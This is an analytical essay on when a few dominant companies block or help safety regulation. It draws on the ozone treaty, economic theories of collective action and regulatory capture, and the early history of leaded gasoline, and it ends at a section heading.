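# When a few dominant companies block safety regulation, and when they help it

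## The claim that a small number of companies makes safety rules easier

Industry concentration is the degree to which a few companies account for the sales or output of a market. The market for large passenger jets is more concentrated than the market for bread, because two companies build most of the jets and thousands of firms bake bread. Economists study concentration mostly for its effect on prices, but it also affects safety governance, meaning the laws, treaties, standards and enforceable agreements that aim to reduce the harm a product does. A safety rule usually has to bind the companies that make the product, and the number of companies affects how they respond to the rule.

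Many people who write about regulation think a government can regulate a dangerous technology more easily when five companies make it than when five hundred do. Writers on AI policy have recently made the same claim about the few developers of the most capable systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes these developers' work as "relatively legible to the law."

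The histories of leaded gasoline, cigarettes and car exhaust are hard to reconcile with the claim that a small number of companies makes safety rules easier. A handful of producers dominated each market, and for years they used their small number to hold off rules or control the research on harm. But some of these companies later accepted rules, so the cases do not show that concentration is simply bad for safety. They also do not show what else must be true for a small number of companies to make a regulator's work easier.

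### The Montreal Protocol as the usual example

People who make this claim usually point to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are stable, nontoxic chemicals that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that filters out harmful ultraviolet light. The producers disputed this for about a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40 percent below its level in the 1960s, and in September 1987 governments signed the treaty, which required them to halve CFC production. Later revisions required them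 to phase it out.

Production of ozone-depleting substances has since fallen by 98 percent. Adil Najam, founding dean of Boston University's school of global studies, partly credits the structure of the industry. A "key factor was that CFCs were produced by a small number of companies", he says in *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from GESDA, a Geneva science and diplomacy foundation. DuPont, the American market leader, made a quarter of the world's CFCs, and once it accepted a phase-out, the rest of the industry could follow.

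Part of the reasoning behind such remarks is that a few companies are easier to bargain with than many. Officials who want an industry to change have to learn what the change would cost, how fast factories could convert, and whether another product could replace the harmful one. The companies hold most of this knowledge. If there are five of them, an official can hear them all in a week, and each company can watch whether the other four keep to the deal. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) contrasts the "small group of large CFC producers" with the industries that bought the chemicals, which ranged from refrigerator repairers to large electronics manufacturers and were too varied to act together. Within months of the treaty, thirteen producers from around the world had set up joint programmes to test replacement chemicals for toxicity and environmental effects, which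 would probably have been hard for thousands of repair shops to do.

Inspection is also simpler when there are few producers. Only a limited number of factories could make CFCs in the late 1980s, so governments could monitor the quantities produced, according to University of South Carolina's *Background and Issues*, a page of teaching material for a law course. Inspectors did not have to track products such as spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes a reliable system for reporting CFC production that DuPont had already helped to build through the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade association (a body through which competing companies act together, including in politics).

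Liability can also be easier to enforce when few companies sell a product. A person who sues over a harmful product normally has to show who made it, which is difficult when many companies sell the same thing. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but could not tell which of roughly 200 makers had supplied it. The California Supreme Court let her proceed against companies that together held a substantial share of the market, with each company's share of the damages matching its share of sales. This remedy works best in a concentrated market, where a few defendants account for most sales.

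These reasons are sensible, but the ozone case supports them less than it seems to, partly because of timing. DuPont already had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s, and the industry then spent a decade opposing most controls. Because the number of producers was small throughout, it cannot by itself explain why international limits came in 1987 and not in 1977.

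A second difficulty is that small groups of producers pushed in opposite directions in different countries. Germany had only two CFC makers, Hoechst and Solvay. In 1989 both set 1995 as the year they would stop production and urged their government to seek matching cuts across Europe, and Germany went on to press the rest of the European Community for an early phase-out. Britain and France were home to two of the leading producers, ICI and Atochem, and both governments slowed the effort. Hoechst had also supported delay during the treaty talks. Having few companies does seem to let one or two boardroom decisions change a country's position quickly, but the change can be toward regulation or away from it.

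The companies that bought CFCs also complicate this account. Electronics firms were many and scattered, and at first they insisted they could not do without CFC-113, a cleaning solvent. Several then found other ways to clean circuit boards, or stopped needing to clean them, and Falkner reports that world consumption of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Refrigeration companies worked closely with the chemical producers and waited for them to supply a replacement. Their use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Technical barriers explain some of the difference, but Falkner also blames refrigeration companies' close ties to the producers.

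Epstein, Pérez and colleagues (2014), in *Governing the invisible commons*, find that earlier studies of the Montreal Protocol stress the limited number of major producers, along with advances in science and the availability of substitutes. They conclude that the protocol's success may have come from many factors interacting, and they warn against drawing much from a single case. That caution seems right, because the protocol is consistent with the claim that having few producers makes rules easier, and just as consistent with the claim that it does so only when a profitable substitute is close at hand.

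### Companies and states

Discussions of the ozone treaty often confuse the number of companies that made CFCs with the number of governments that had to agree. Matthew Paterson of the University of Manchester, also interviewed for the GESDA article, remarks that "it's easier to get 20 people to agree than 200". He is referring to negotiators and the effort to keep the matter out of the UN General Assembly. Regulating a product made by only three companies can still require the consent of every government, and one country's parliament can act alone on a product made there by thousands of workshops.

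The best-known state-level explanation of the Montreal Protocol hardly depends on the number of companies. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that the United States led because officials expected the benefits to exceed the costs by so much that the country would gain even by cutting CFCs alone. If so, the treaty did not pose the usual collective action problem, in which a group fails to get what all its members want because each leaves the cost to the others. Sunstein does credit American companies with leading the search for substitutes, so the two explanations can both be partly true. Limiting negotiations to a few states does not guarantee success either. Five governments drafted the Copenhagen climate accord of 2009, and countries they had left out rejected it as illegitimate.

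Industry concentration affects treaties mainly through what companies persuade their own governments to do. In the ozone talks, the European Community, then twelve countries, was the main opponent of controls. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, traces its position largely to data from "a few major companies", among them ICI, Atochem and Hoechst, in his testimony *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). Company executives often sat on official delegations, and his team once came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead.

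### How economists measure concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the four-firm concentration ratio, or C4, which is the combined market share of an industry's four largest companies. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Economic Census* gives this ratio for each industry, along with the shares of the largest 8, 20 and 50 companies. *Still Insignificant* (2025), a report from ITIF, a Washington think tank that doubts concentration is a growing problem, counts 42 American industries out of 889 in which the top four hold 80 percent or more of the market. That is under 5 percent, so the situation the claim describes is unusual.

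C4 has a blind spot, because it ignores how the four companies divide their share. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, corrects for this. It is the sum of the squares of every company's market share, with shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four companies hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market. The index is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000. Four equal companies would give 2,500, a hundred equal companies 100, and a monopoly 10,000. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones, so the index rises when a company takes market share from smaller ones, even if the number of companies stays the same.

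Two markets can therefore have the same C4 but quite different structures. In both, the top four firms might hold 80 percent and twenty others 1 percent each. If the top four have 20 percent apiece, the HHI is 1,620. If one has 65 percent and the other three have 5 percent each, it is 4,320. Under the merger guidelines that the American antitrust agencies issued in 2023, a market above 1,800 counts as highly concentrated, so only the second market qualifies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has kept those guidelines in force under its current chairman, and its lawyers apply them to mergers between AI companies, Brown reports in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (2026).

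Both measures depend on how the market is defined. DuPont's share of American CFC capacity, more than half, alone adds over 2,500 points to the index. Its share of world capacity, just under a quarter, adds only about 600. The national or regional figure is probably the better guide here, since CFCs were cheap relative to the cost of shipping them and producers built their plants near large markets. Official statistics seldom help with a question this narrow. Decker and Williams (2023), in *A note on industry concentration measurement*, point out that the United States publishes data on industry sales concentration only twice a decade, and late. The statistics also cover broad industries, whereas the harm usually comes from a single product. Studies of historical cases mostly have to rely on a count of the main producers and a rough idea of their shares.

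### Blocking and enabling

Companies block a safety rule when they prevent or delay it, or make it less protective than it would otherwise have been. The most familiar form is delay, as when DuPont told Congress and the regulatory agencies in the 1970s that they could safely wait two or three years for better science on CFCs. Companies can also accept a rule in principle but weaken it. In 1987, European producers agreed to limit world CFC production, but only at levels that allowed some continued growth.

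Control of the evidence is harder to define, because paying for research is not the same as controlling it. In 1985 the British government stopped funding the Antarctic mission that had found the ozone hole, and the American chemical producers' trade association made up the money. Benedick says that the companies hoped controls on their chemicals would prove unnecessary but wanted the question resolved either way. Producers control the evidence when they decide which questions researchers ask or which results reach the public. Independent evidence is research on harm that producers neither pay for nor control.

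The last form of blocking is an agreement among rival companies that none will introduce a safer design before the others. Regulators often learn what is possible from the first company to do it, so such an agreement also deprives them of proof that a stricter rule would work.

A company can enable a safety rule by accepting it, supporting it, or helping to enforce it. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted international controls in September 1986, three months before formal negotiations opened. Hoechst and Solvay went further in 1989 and lobbied for cuts across Europe. DuPont helped set up shared production records, which make a rule easier to enforce.

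Both definitions depend on how a company acts on the proposal under consideration at the time, whatever its motive. A company that backs a rule because it expects to sell the substitute is still enabling the rule. The same company can block one proposal and enable another.

### The cases

The counts below are of the main producers, and some of them are rough.

| Product and place | Years | Main producers | Outcome |
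|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline, United States | 1921 to 1966 | One seller of the lead additive at first, four by the mid-1960s | Blocking: the industry paid for nearly all research on harm |
| Cigarettes, United States | Since 1953 | Six | Blocking for four decades, until one company broke ranks, that is, left the common position |
| Exhaust controls on cars, United States | 1953 to 1969 | Four | Blocking: an agreement not to compete, which ended in an antitrust settlement |
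| Exhaust cleaning in diesel cars, European Union | 2009 to 2014 | Three German groups, among other carmakers | Blocking: an agreement not to compete, which ended in fines |
| Limits on lead in gasoline, United States | 1970s and 1980s | More than 100 refiners of very unequal size | Resistance, then support from large refiners |
| CFCs, worldwide | 1974 to 1990 | Thirteen in the joint testing programmes, with DuPont the largest | Blocking, then enabling |
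| PFOA, a chemical used to make nonstick coatings, United States | 1981 to 2015 | One main maker until about 2000; eight companies in the phase-out | Blocking: DuPont withheld evidence; a negotiated phase-out followed |
| The most capable AI models, mainly United States | 2023 to 2026 | A handful | Unsettled: companies have backed some rules and fought others |

The list overrepresents conflict. Historians know about these industries because somebody sued them, subpoenaed their files or negotiated with them in public, while a small group of companies that accepted a safety rule without a fight leaves few records. The number of rows marked "blocking" is therefore poor evidence of how often concentrated industries block rules.

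## Theory: why a few companies can organise, and which way they push

The usual explanation of why a small industry can act together comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued, contrary to what most social scientists of his time assumed, that people with a common interest often will not work together to advance it, even if every one of them would gain. This is because what they want is usually a collective good, meaning that once one member of the group has obtained it, nobody can stop the others from enjoying it. If a lobbyist wins a tax cut for an industry, every company in the industry pays less tax, including the ones that never paid the lobbyist.

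Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost an industry $100 million a year, and a campaign to delay it for a year would cost $10 million. If the industry consists of four equal companies, each would lose $25 million to the rule, so any one of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign, even if the other three contributed nothing. If the industry were instead split among 400 equal companies, each would lose $250,000. A company that paid for the campaign alone would spend forty times what it saved, and one that gave a few thousand dollars would barely improve the campaign's chances. Most will wait for somebody else to pay, and the rule will go through, even though the campaign would have saved the industry ten times its cost.

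The people the rule protects are even less able to organise. If it makes 200 million people better off by $1 each, their total gain is $200 million, twenty times the price of the campaign. But few people would give up an evening for one dollar, and many of the 200 million will never learn that the rule exists. The four companies can therefore stop a rule whose benefits are twice what it costs them.

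Olson stated the condition in general form. Let V be the value of the collective good to the whole group, C the cost of obtaining it, and F the fraction of the value that one member receives. That member comes out ahead by paying for everything if

F × V > C, which is the same as F > C / V.

In the example, C / V is 10 / 100, or 0.1. Each of the four companies has an F of 0.25, and each of the 400 has an F of 0.0025. The dividing line is ten equal companies. Each of the four would still pay for the campaign alone if its chance of success were above 40 percent.

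Organising is hardest when companies have equal shares. Suppose one company has a quarter of the industry and 300 small ones divide the rest. The large company still stands to lose $25 million and still pays, yet the HHI is only about 640, far too low to count as highly concentrated. One company with a large stake can therefore be enough, and the usual measures of concentration may not show it. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, because the large company pays for everyone.

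A company that pays for a campaign alone also tends to spend too little on it. If it has a quarter of the industry, it keeps a quarter of whatever the campaign saves, so it will not spend another dollar unless that dollar saves the industry at least four. A monopolist would keep all the savings, so it would continue until the last dollar spent saved only one dollar. Olson therefore expected small groups to act, but to spend less than would be best for the group as a whole.

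If the campaign instead costs $40 million, no single company will pay for it to save $25 million, but the four together would gain by spending $40 million to save $100 million. Olson called this an intermediate group. Each company knows that the others will notice if it stops paying and may stop too, so they may reach an agreement, but Olson thought the outcome indeterminate. The 400 companies form what he called a latent group, which acts only if something rewards or punishes members individually. Trade associations often reward members with industry statistics, credit references on customers or help with collecting bills.

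Olson's evidence was mostly about who organises. In 1950 a congressional committee compiled an index of lobbying organisations. It listed 1,247, not counting Indian tribes, and 825 of them represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members. These figures fit the argument that small industries organise easily, but they do not measure how often such industries win.

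There is also a dispute over whether the number of companies matters as much as Olson thought. In *Soc 626 Interests and the Problem of Collective Action*, a University of Wisconsin course page, the sociologist Pamela Oliver warns that his argument is misleading and offers a proof that his equations do not depend on group size. The example helps show how that could be. The 400 companies stayed idle because the same $100 million loss was spread more thinly among them. If each of the 400 stood to lose $25 million, each would pay for the campaign alone, as the four did. Whether a company acts depends on the size of its stake relative to the cost of acting, and the number of companies is a stand-in for that. It is probably a good stand-in when a rule puts a fixed total cost on one industry.

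Lobbying also differs from collusion in that a company that does not contribute does the others little harm. Olson observed that an agreement to hold something off the market usually needs every company to take part, which makes each one both a rival and an indispensable partner. If four carmakers agree not to sell a cleaner engine and one of them sells it, the agreement fails. So a small industry should find it easier to lobby together than to suppress a safer design together, and a single company that defects should do more damage to the suppression than to the lobbying.

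The same arithmetic applies to a rule that helps the industry. If the rule raised the industry's profits by $100 million a year, each of the four companies would gain $25 million and would pay $10 million to get the rule passed, while the 400 would again leave it to somebody else. Having fewer companies makes it easier for them to act together, whether they support a rule or oppose it. Economists still build on this reasoning, for example in a model by Cowgill, Prat and Valletti in which mergers increase lobbying under broad conditions.

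The companies may also disagree. Suppose the rule would bring one of the four $30 million and cost the other three $20 million each. Each company then has a reason to spend $10 million, three to oppose the rule and one to support it. Officials gain an ally with inside knowledge of the industry, which they would not have if all four stood to lose.

### Rules that companies want

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits the industry. He took from Olson the point that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers do, according to an essay in ProMarket (2021), a magazine from the university's Stigler Center.

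Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from the state: money, barriers that keep new companies out, measures against competing products, and a government body that will fix prices. A subsidy attracts new companies that want a share of it, so an industry with real influence will usually prefer barriers. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated American airlines, had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

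Among Stigler's examples, the limit on the weight of trucks comes closest to a safety rule. Every American state had adopted one by the early 1930s. The public had reason to want limits because heavy trucks damaged the roads, and the railroads had reason to want them because trucks were taking their short-distance freight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. Stigler compared the states and found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railroads hauled freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limit for four-wheel trucks but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks, where the effect of good roads was too weak to distinguish from chance.

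Stigler wrote that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behaviour, and he could only conjecture that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into a campaign. He also thought small companies had more weight in politics than in the market. When the government gave out quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8 percent.

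Another ProMarket essay, written for the article's fiftieth anniversary, lists as the article's first weakness that Stigler "overclaims". This seems fair, since the regulation of airlines and trucking is a poor guide to rules on poisons. His article has still become the standard reference for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used that phrase in it.

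The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a milder version, in which even a rule that improves health or safety on balance can favour large companies over small ones, according to the summary in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Drug companies have to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, and an established company can bear the expense much more easily than a small innovator. The American banking reforms of 2010 had a similar effect, and many smaller banks left the business.

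Economists call seeking such a rule "raising rivals' costs". Suppose a safety rule adds $1 per unit to a large company's costs and $3 per unit to its small competitors' costs, because the large company spreads the expense of testing over many more sales. If the small companies must charge $3 more to stay in business, the large one can charge nearly $3 more as well. It then earns almost $2 more per unit than before, though it may sell somewhat fewer units. Four identical companies could use this strategy against newcomers but not against one another.

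Companies sometimes lobby for environmental rules for similar reasons. The Cato Institute (1996), a libertarian think tank generally critical of regulation, published the example of a coalition of gas, wind, solar and geothermal power producers that lobbied for deep cuts in greenhouse gases. Such cuts hurt coal and oil producers, whose customers would have switched to the coalition's members.

In *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, Peter Pashigian, also at Chicago, studied American manufacturing before and after the clean air and clean water laws of 1970 and 1972 to see whether environmental rules favour large plants. In the twenty industries that spent most on pollution control relative to their output, the average market share of small plants rose from 25 percent in 1958 to 30 percent in 1972, then fell back to 25 percent by 1977. He estimated that it would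 have reached about 32 percent without the environmental rules, after allowing for energy prices and new workplace safety rules. This is decent evidence that large plants gained on small ones. Pashigian left open whether the surviving plants earned higher returns, and whether any of their owners had foreseen the effect when Congress was debating the laws.

### Who gains and who pays

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson set out a scheme that covers both Stigler's airlines and Olson's four companies fighting a costly rule, which look like opposite cases. He classified rules by whether the benefits and the costs are each concentrated on a few with large stakes or diffuse, meaning spread over many with small stakes.

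| Benefits | Costs | Wilson's term | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | An industry obtains a favourable rule with little opposition |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | The rule fails unless somebody arouses the public |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest-group politics | Organised groups fight each other |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | General opinion decides |

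Most safety rules put their costs on one industry and spread their benefits across the public. Wilson argues that such rules can pass when a determined person, often with a scandal or disaster to point to, organises on the public's behalf. Ralph Nader, the lawyer and consumer advocate, did this for car safety in the 1960s. This work is harder in a concentrated market, because the costs fall on a few companies. If those companies can pass the whole cost on to customers, though, it is spread widely and they have little reason to fight the rule.

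Wilson's scheme allows a rule to change rows, and Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell (1994) examined what happens when it does in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, using environmental cases including air quality, groundwater depletion and the Montreal Protocol. They concluded that regulations work best when they "confer tangible benefits on the regulated". In what they call Stiglerian situations, the regulated companies benefit and the costs are spread thinly over many people. The companies lobby for the rule and keep defending it, so it tends to be stable. In Olsonian situations, the benefits are spread thinly and the costs fall on a few, who fight harder than the many beneficiaries, so the rule tends to be unstable.

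Groundwater shows how the interest of a few can coincide with everyone's. If all the farmers above an aquifer pump freely, the water runs out. Suppose the state gives the existing well owners fixed pumping rights and forbids new wells. The aquifer survives, and the owners are also protected from new competitors, so they have good reason to keep defending the rule. Farmers who would have moved in lose out, as do shoppers who buy the crops. Oye and Maxwell (1993), in their conference paper *On Reconciling Particularistic and General Interests*, call this "cartelization by regulation". They are moderately optimistic about it, although they admit that newcomers and consumers may lose out.

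When a rule is not profitable for the companies, Oye and Maxwell suggest that governments can compensate them. In the example at the start, the rule costs four companies $100 million and is worth $200 million to the public. If taxpayers gave the companies $100 million, the public would still be $100 million better off and the companies would have no reason to campaign against the rule. Bargaining should be simpler with four companies than with 400. But a company that expects compensation has a reason to resist until it is paid, and, as Stigler warned, payments can attract new claimants.

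Their conclusion rests on a handful of cases and is mainly about whether rules last. A rule can last because it protects the industry better than it protects anyone else. A company that profits from one rule may also later oppose a stricter one that would help a competitor. So the finding gives some reason to expect companies to support some rules, but less reason to expect those rules to be good.

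### Restraint as a way to avoid a law

Companies can also do part of what a law would require, in the hope that nobody will then bother to pass it. In 1995 six of Wall Street's largest securities firms tried to head off legal restrictions by agreeing to tighten their own controls on the sale of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) begin with this and similar examples in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) and work out when the tactic succeeds.

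Their model has three stages. First, the companies in an industry decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Second, consumers see these cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which takes money and effort. If they do, the companies lobby against them and the government sets a rule somewhere between what the two sides want. Third, the companies produce and sell under whatever rules now exist. Because the companies foresee the later stages, they choose their voluntary cuts with the consumers' decision in mind.

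Suppose consumers could win a law worth $60 million to them by spending $40 million on a campaign. They would gain $20 million, so they organise. If the companies first make pollution cuts worth $30 million to consumers, the law would add only another $30 million, and a $40 million campaign is no longer worthwhile. Without campaigning, consumers gain $30 million instead of $20 million. The companies avoid half of the clean-up and their own lobbying costs. Both sides are better off, but the air is dirtier than it would have been under the law.

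Maxwell and colleagues show that this works only within a range. If consumers find it very hard to organise, the companies face no threat and do nothing. If consumers find it very easy, the companies would have to give up so much that they prefer to fight. The range is wider when the companies can agree on their voluntary cuts, and the three economists see this as a reason for antitrust authorities to allow such agreements. Allowing them could also shelter companies that agree to do too little. Under the definition of blocking used for the historical cases, a company that forestalls a law this way has blocked it, even if people are safer than before.

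The paper's evidence comes from seventeen toxic chemicals that no law then limited. American factories cut their total releases of these chemicals by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, and the economists use this membership as a measure of the threat of regulation. They allowed for the possibility that pollution drives people to join, but membership may still partly reflect how much a state's people, including its factory managers, care about pollution. In 1987 the federal government also began requiring companies to disclose their releases, and Maxwell and colleagues think that disclosure strengthened the threat of regulation in most states.

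Voluntary promises are less reliable when nobody checks them. The 1984 disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety commitments. Andrew King and Michael Lenox reported in 2000 that companies in the programme had not reduced their toxic emissions any faster than companies outside it. The association had no explicit penalties for members that did not meet the commitments, and a heavily polluting company could join to improve its reputation.

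### Six conditions to test

None of these works was written to explain when having only a few companies makes a regulator's job easier, but their arguments suggest six conditions, at least some of which may have to hold.

1. The companies can profit from the rule. They may sell a substitute, meaning a product that can replace the harmful one, or the rule may burden their competitors more than it burdens them. This follows most directly from Stigler and from Oye and Maxwell.
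2. Their interests differ. If all the producers would lose about equally, they have every reason to stay together. If one would lose less, or gain, it may break ranks and give the regulator an ally.
3. The product is a small part of their revenue. Olson's formula gives no support here, since it compares a company's loss with the price of a campaign and ignores the rest of its business. The reasoning concerns survival. A company that sells nothing else may spend all it has to stop a ban, while one with many other products can drop this one and may fear that a long fight will harm its name elsewhere.
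4. Independent evidence exists. People cannot organise against a harm they have never heard of, and Wilson's determined outsider needs something to show the public. If the producers pay for nearly all the research, both are less likely.
5. A worse law or liability threatens. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, companies give ground only because they expect something more expensive if they do not. Lawsuits could have the same effect.
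6. Compliance can be checked. A company that keeps to a rule while its competitors cheat loses money, so it has little reason to support a rule that nobody can enforce. Responsible Care is a warning on this point.

These six conditions are hypotheses, and some have more theory behind them than others. Having few producers makes the last condition easier to meet, since there are fewer factories to inspect. It probably makes independent evidence harder to get, because a large company gains enough from favourable research to pay for it alone, just as it does with a campaign. Six conditions are also a lot for the number of cases available, so it is usually possible to find one that fits an outcome after the event. More useful evidence would be a case where a condition held and the companies kept blocking regulation, or where they changed course soon after one condition changed and the rest stayed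 the same.

A more serious objection is that public pressure alone may explain the outcomes. The clean air and clean water laws of the early 1970s put heavy costs on American industry for the benefit of the general public. Under Olson's theory such laws should rarely pass, but these did. Olson allowed for something like this. He thought a small industry was powerful on its own narrow questions because it was usually the only organised group involved, and much weaker on questions that divided the whole country. If so, a regulator may mostly need an alarmed public, and the six conditions could be effects of that alarm. Companies look for substitutes when they see a ban coming, legislators threaten harsh laws when voters are angry, and governments fund research into what worries people.

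This is hard to rule out from any single case, because the pressure and the conditions tend to rise together. Comparisons between companies under similar pressure help more. Electronics firms moved away from CFCs sooner than refrigeration companies did, even though both came under the ozone treaty. Technical obstacles explain some of that gap, and public alarm does not seem to explain the rest well. But without the treaty, the electronics firms might have kept insisting that they needed CFCs as a solvent.

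## Company archives: leaded gasoline, 1921 to 1966

Public alarm was not enough to bring lasting limits on leaded gasoline in the 1920s. In October 1924, workers at a New Jersey refinery began dying of lead poisoning. New York newspapers covered the story day after day, and several cities and states banned the fuel. By the summer of 1926, it was back on sale in most of the country. For the next four decades, almost all the research on its health effects came from a laboratory funded by the fuel's makers.

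Historians know a good deal about the episode from letters and memos not meant for publication. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) draws on the federal archives. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) draws on about forty file drawers of General Motors papers that became available in 1991. It also uses an internal history that DuPont compiled in 1936, whose author had reason to favor DuPont over its partners. The record also has large gaps. In 1994 no public archive held the laboratory notebooks or the minutes of the board that ran the business.

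### What the additive did and who owned it

In a gasoline engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel and air in a cylinder, and a spark lights it. The harder the piston squeezes, the more work the engine gets out of each gallon. Charles Kettering, General Motors' head of research, said in 1925 that cars used about 5 percent of the energy in their fuel, while an aircraft engine at full load could reach 30 percent. Carmakers could not just raise the compression, because the mixture then burned far too fast and the engine knocked. Knock made a metallic banging that drivers took as a sign that something was broken, and it could damage the engine.

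On 9 December 1921 Kettering's assistant Thomas Midgley put a small amount of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, into a test engine in Dayton, Ohio, and the knocking stopped. A few grams were enough for a gallon of gasoline and cost about a penny.

Three companies controlled the additive. General Motors had discovered it, DuPont made it at Deepwater, New Jersey, and Standard Oil of New Jersey, now part of Exxon, had found a cheaper way to make it. In August 1924 General Motors and Standard formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell it, with Kettering as president and Midgley as vice president. DuPont's interest came from its manufacturing contract and its ownership of about a third of General Motors. Rosner and Markowitz name DuPont as a founder instead of Standard, but the US Supreme Court's *Ethyl Gasoline Corporation et al. v. United States* (1940) noted that a leading gasoline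 manufacturer owned half of Ethyl's stock, which fits Kovarik's account better.

Ethyl held patents on the fluid and on gasoline containing it, granted in 1926 and 1928, and another, granted in 1930, on the method of burning the fuel. American patents then lasted seventeen years, so the last of these expired at the end of 1947. Ethyl had the American market to itself until 1946, when DuPont began selling the fluid under its own name. Other chemical companies such as Nalco and PPG followed. The trial judge in *United States v. Ethyl Gasoline Corporation* (1939) called Ethyl the sole producer of the fluid in the United States. Many refiners made gasoline, but Ethyl had licensed nearly all the leading ones to use its fluid.

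The partners expected to earn a lot from leaded gasoline. In March 1923 Midgley wrote to Kettering that they could count on at least 20 percent of the gasoline sold in the country, at three cents gross a gallon. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) puts that at about $36 million a year, and sales soon far exceeded that.

### Warnings, deaths and bans

Warnings about leaded gasoline began before it went on sale. In October 1922 William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, wrote to the assistant surgeon general that the additive was "a serious menace to the public health". He had heard of several bad poisonings in early production, and he expected lead dust to settle along busy streets. The assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them declined, reasoning that they might take a year and that ordinary use would soon show whether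 there was a risk. He suggested relying on industry for the data.

That December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont's chairman whether anyone had considered the danger to the public. Midgley, answering for the companies, admitted that they had no experimental data but predicted that the average street would be so free of lead that nobody could detect it. Midgley had lead poisoning at the time and went to Florida to recover. Scientists at Harvard, Yale, MIT and a German institute had also written to warn him.

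Leaded gasoline went on sale on 1 February 1923. General Motors understood that nobody would trust its own study, so in September it agreed to pay the US Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, to test exhaust fumes on animals. At first General Motors asked the Bureau only to keep its progress out of the newspapers. By June 1924 the contract required the Bureau to submit its manuscripts for "comment and criticism". Two months later Ethyl asked for the right to approve them as well, and the Bureau agreed. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" in their letters to one another, in case a reporter saw them.

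Concentrated tetraethyl lead attacks the brain. So many of the men at Deepwater hallucinated insects and grabbed at them that they called their building the House of the Butterflies. By the autumn of 1924 the additive had killed several workers at DuPont and two at General Motors in Dayton, but few outsiders had noticed. At the end of October, of the 49 men who worked on it at Standard's Bayway refinery, five died and 35 fell seriously ill.

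DuPont's engineers had visited Bayway in September. According to the company's 1936 history, they were shocked by what they saw, and Standard dismissed their warnings. New Jersey's labour commissioner said afterwards that nobody had told him the men were in danger. The three companies knew about one another's accidents, but they all hoped to profit from the same product, so none of them had much to gain by telling the authorities. The figures in Rosner and Markowitz and in Kovarik's 1994 paper add up to about fifteen deaths at the three sites, while the DuPont history gives seventeen.

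New York City, Philadelphia, New Jersey and other places banned the sale of leaded gasoline. The Bureau of Mines at once released preliminary findings that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Critics at Harvard objected that the Bureau had ventilated the test animals' cages well and had not let lead dust collect in them, as it would in a street or garage. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had turned down an offer to study the additive for General Motors, thought it unfortunate that the company was paying for government experts' work.

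Some defenders of the Bureau's report had ties to Ethyl that the public did not know about. Emery Hayhurst, a respected specialist in industrial disease at the Ohio health department, was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. Rosner and Markowitz found that he wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that quoted reports of "complete safety", and that he secretly passed a labour group's criticisms to the government so that officials could prepare a reply.

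### The conference of May 1925 and the committee's report

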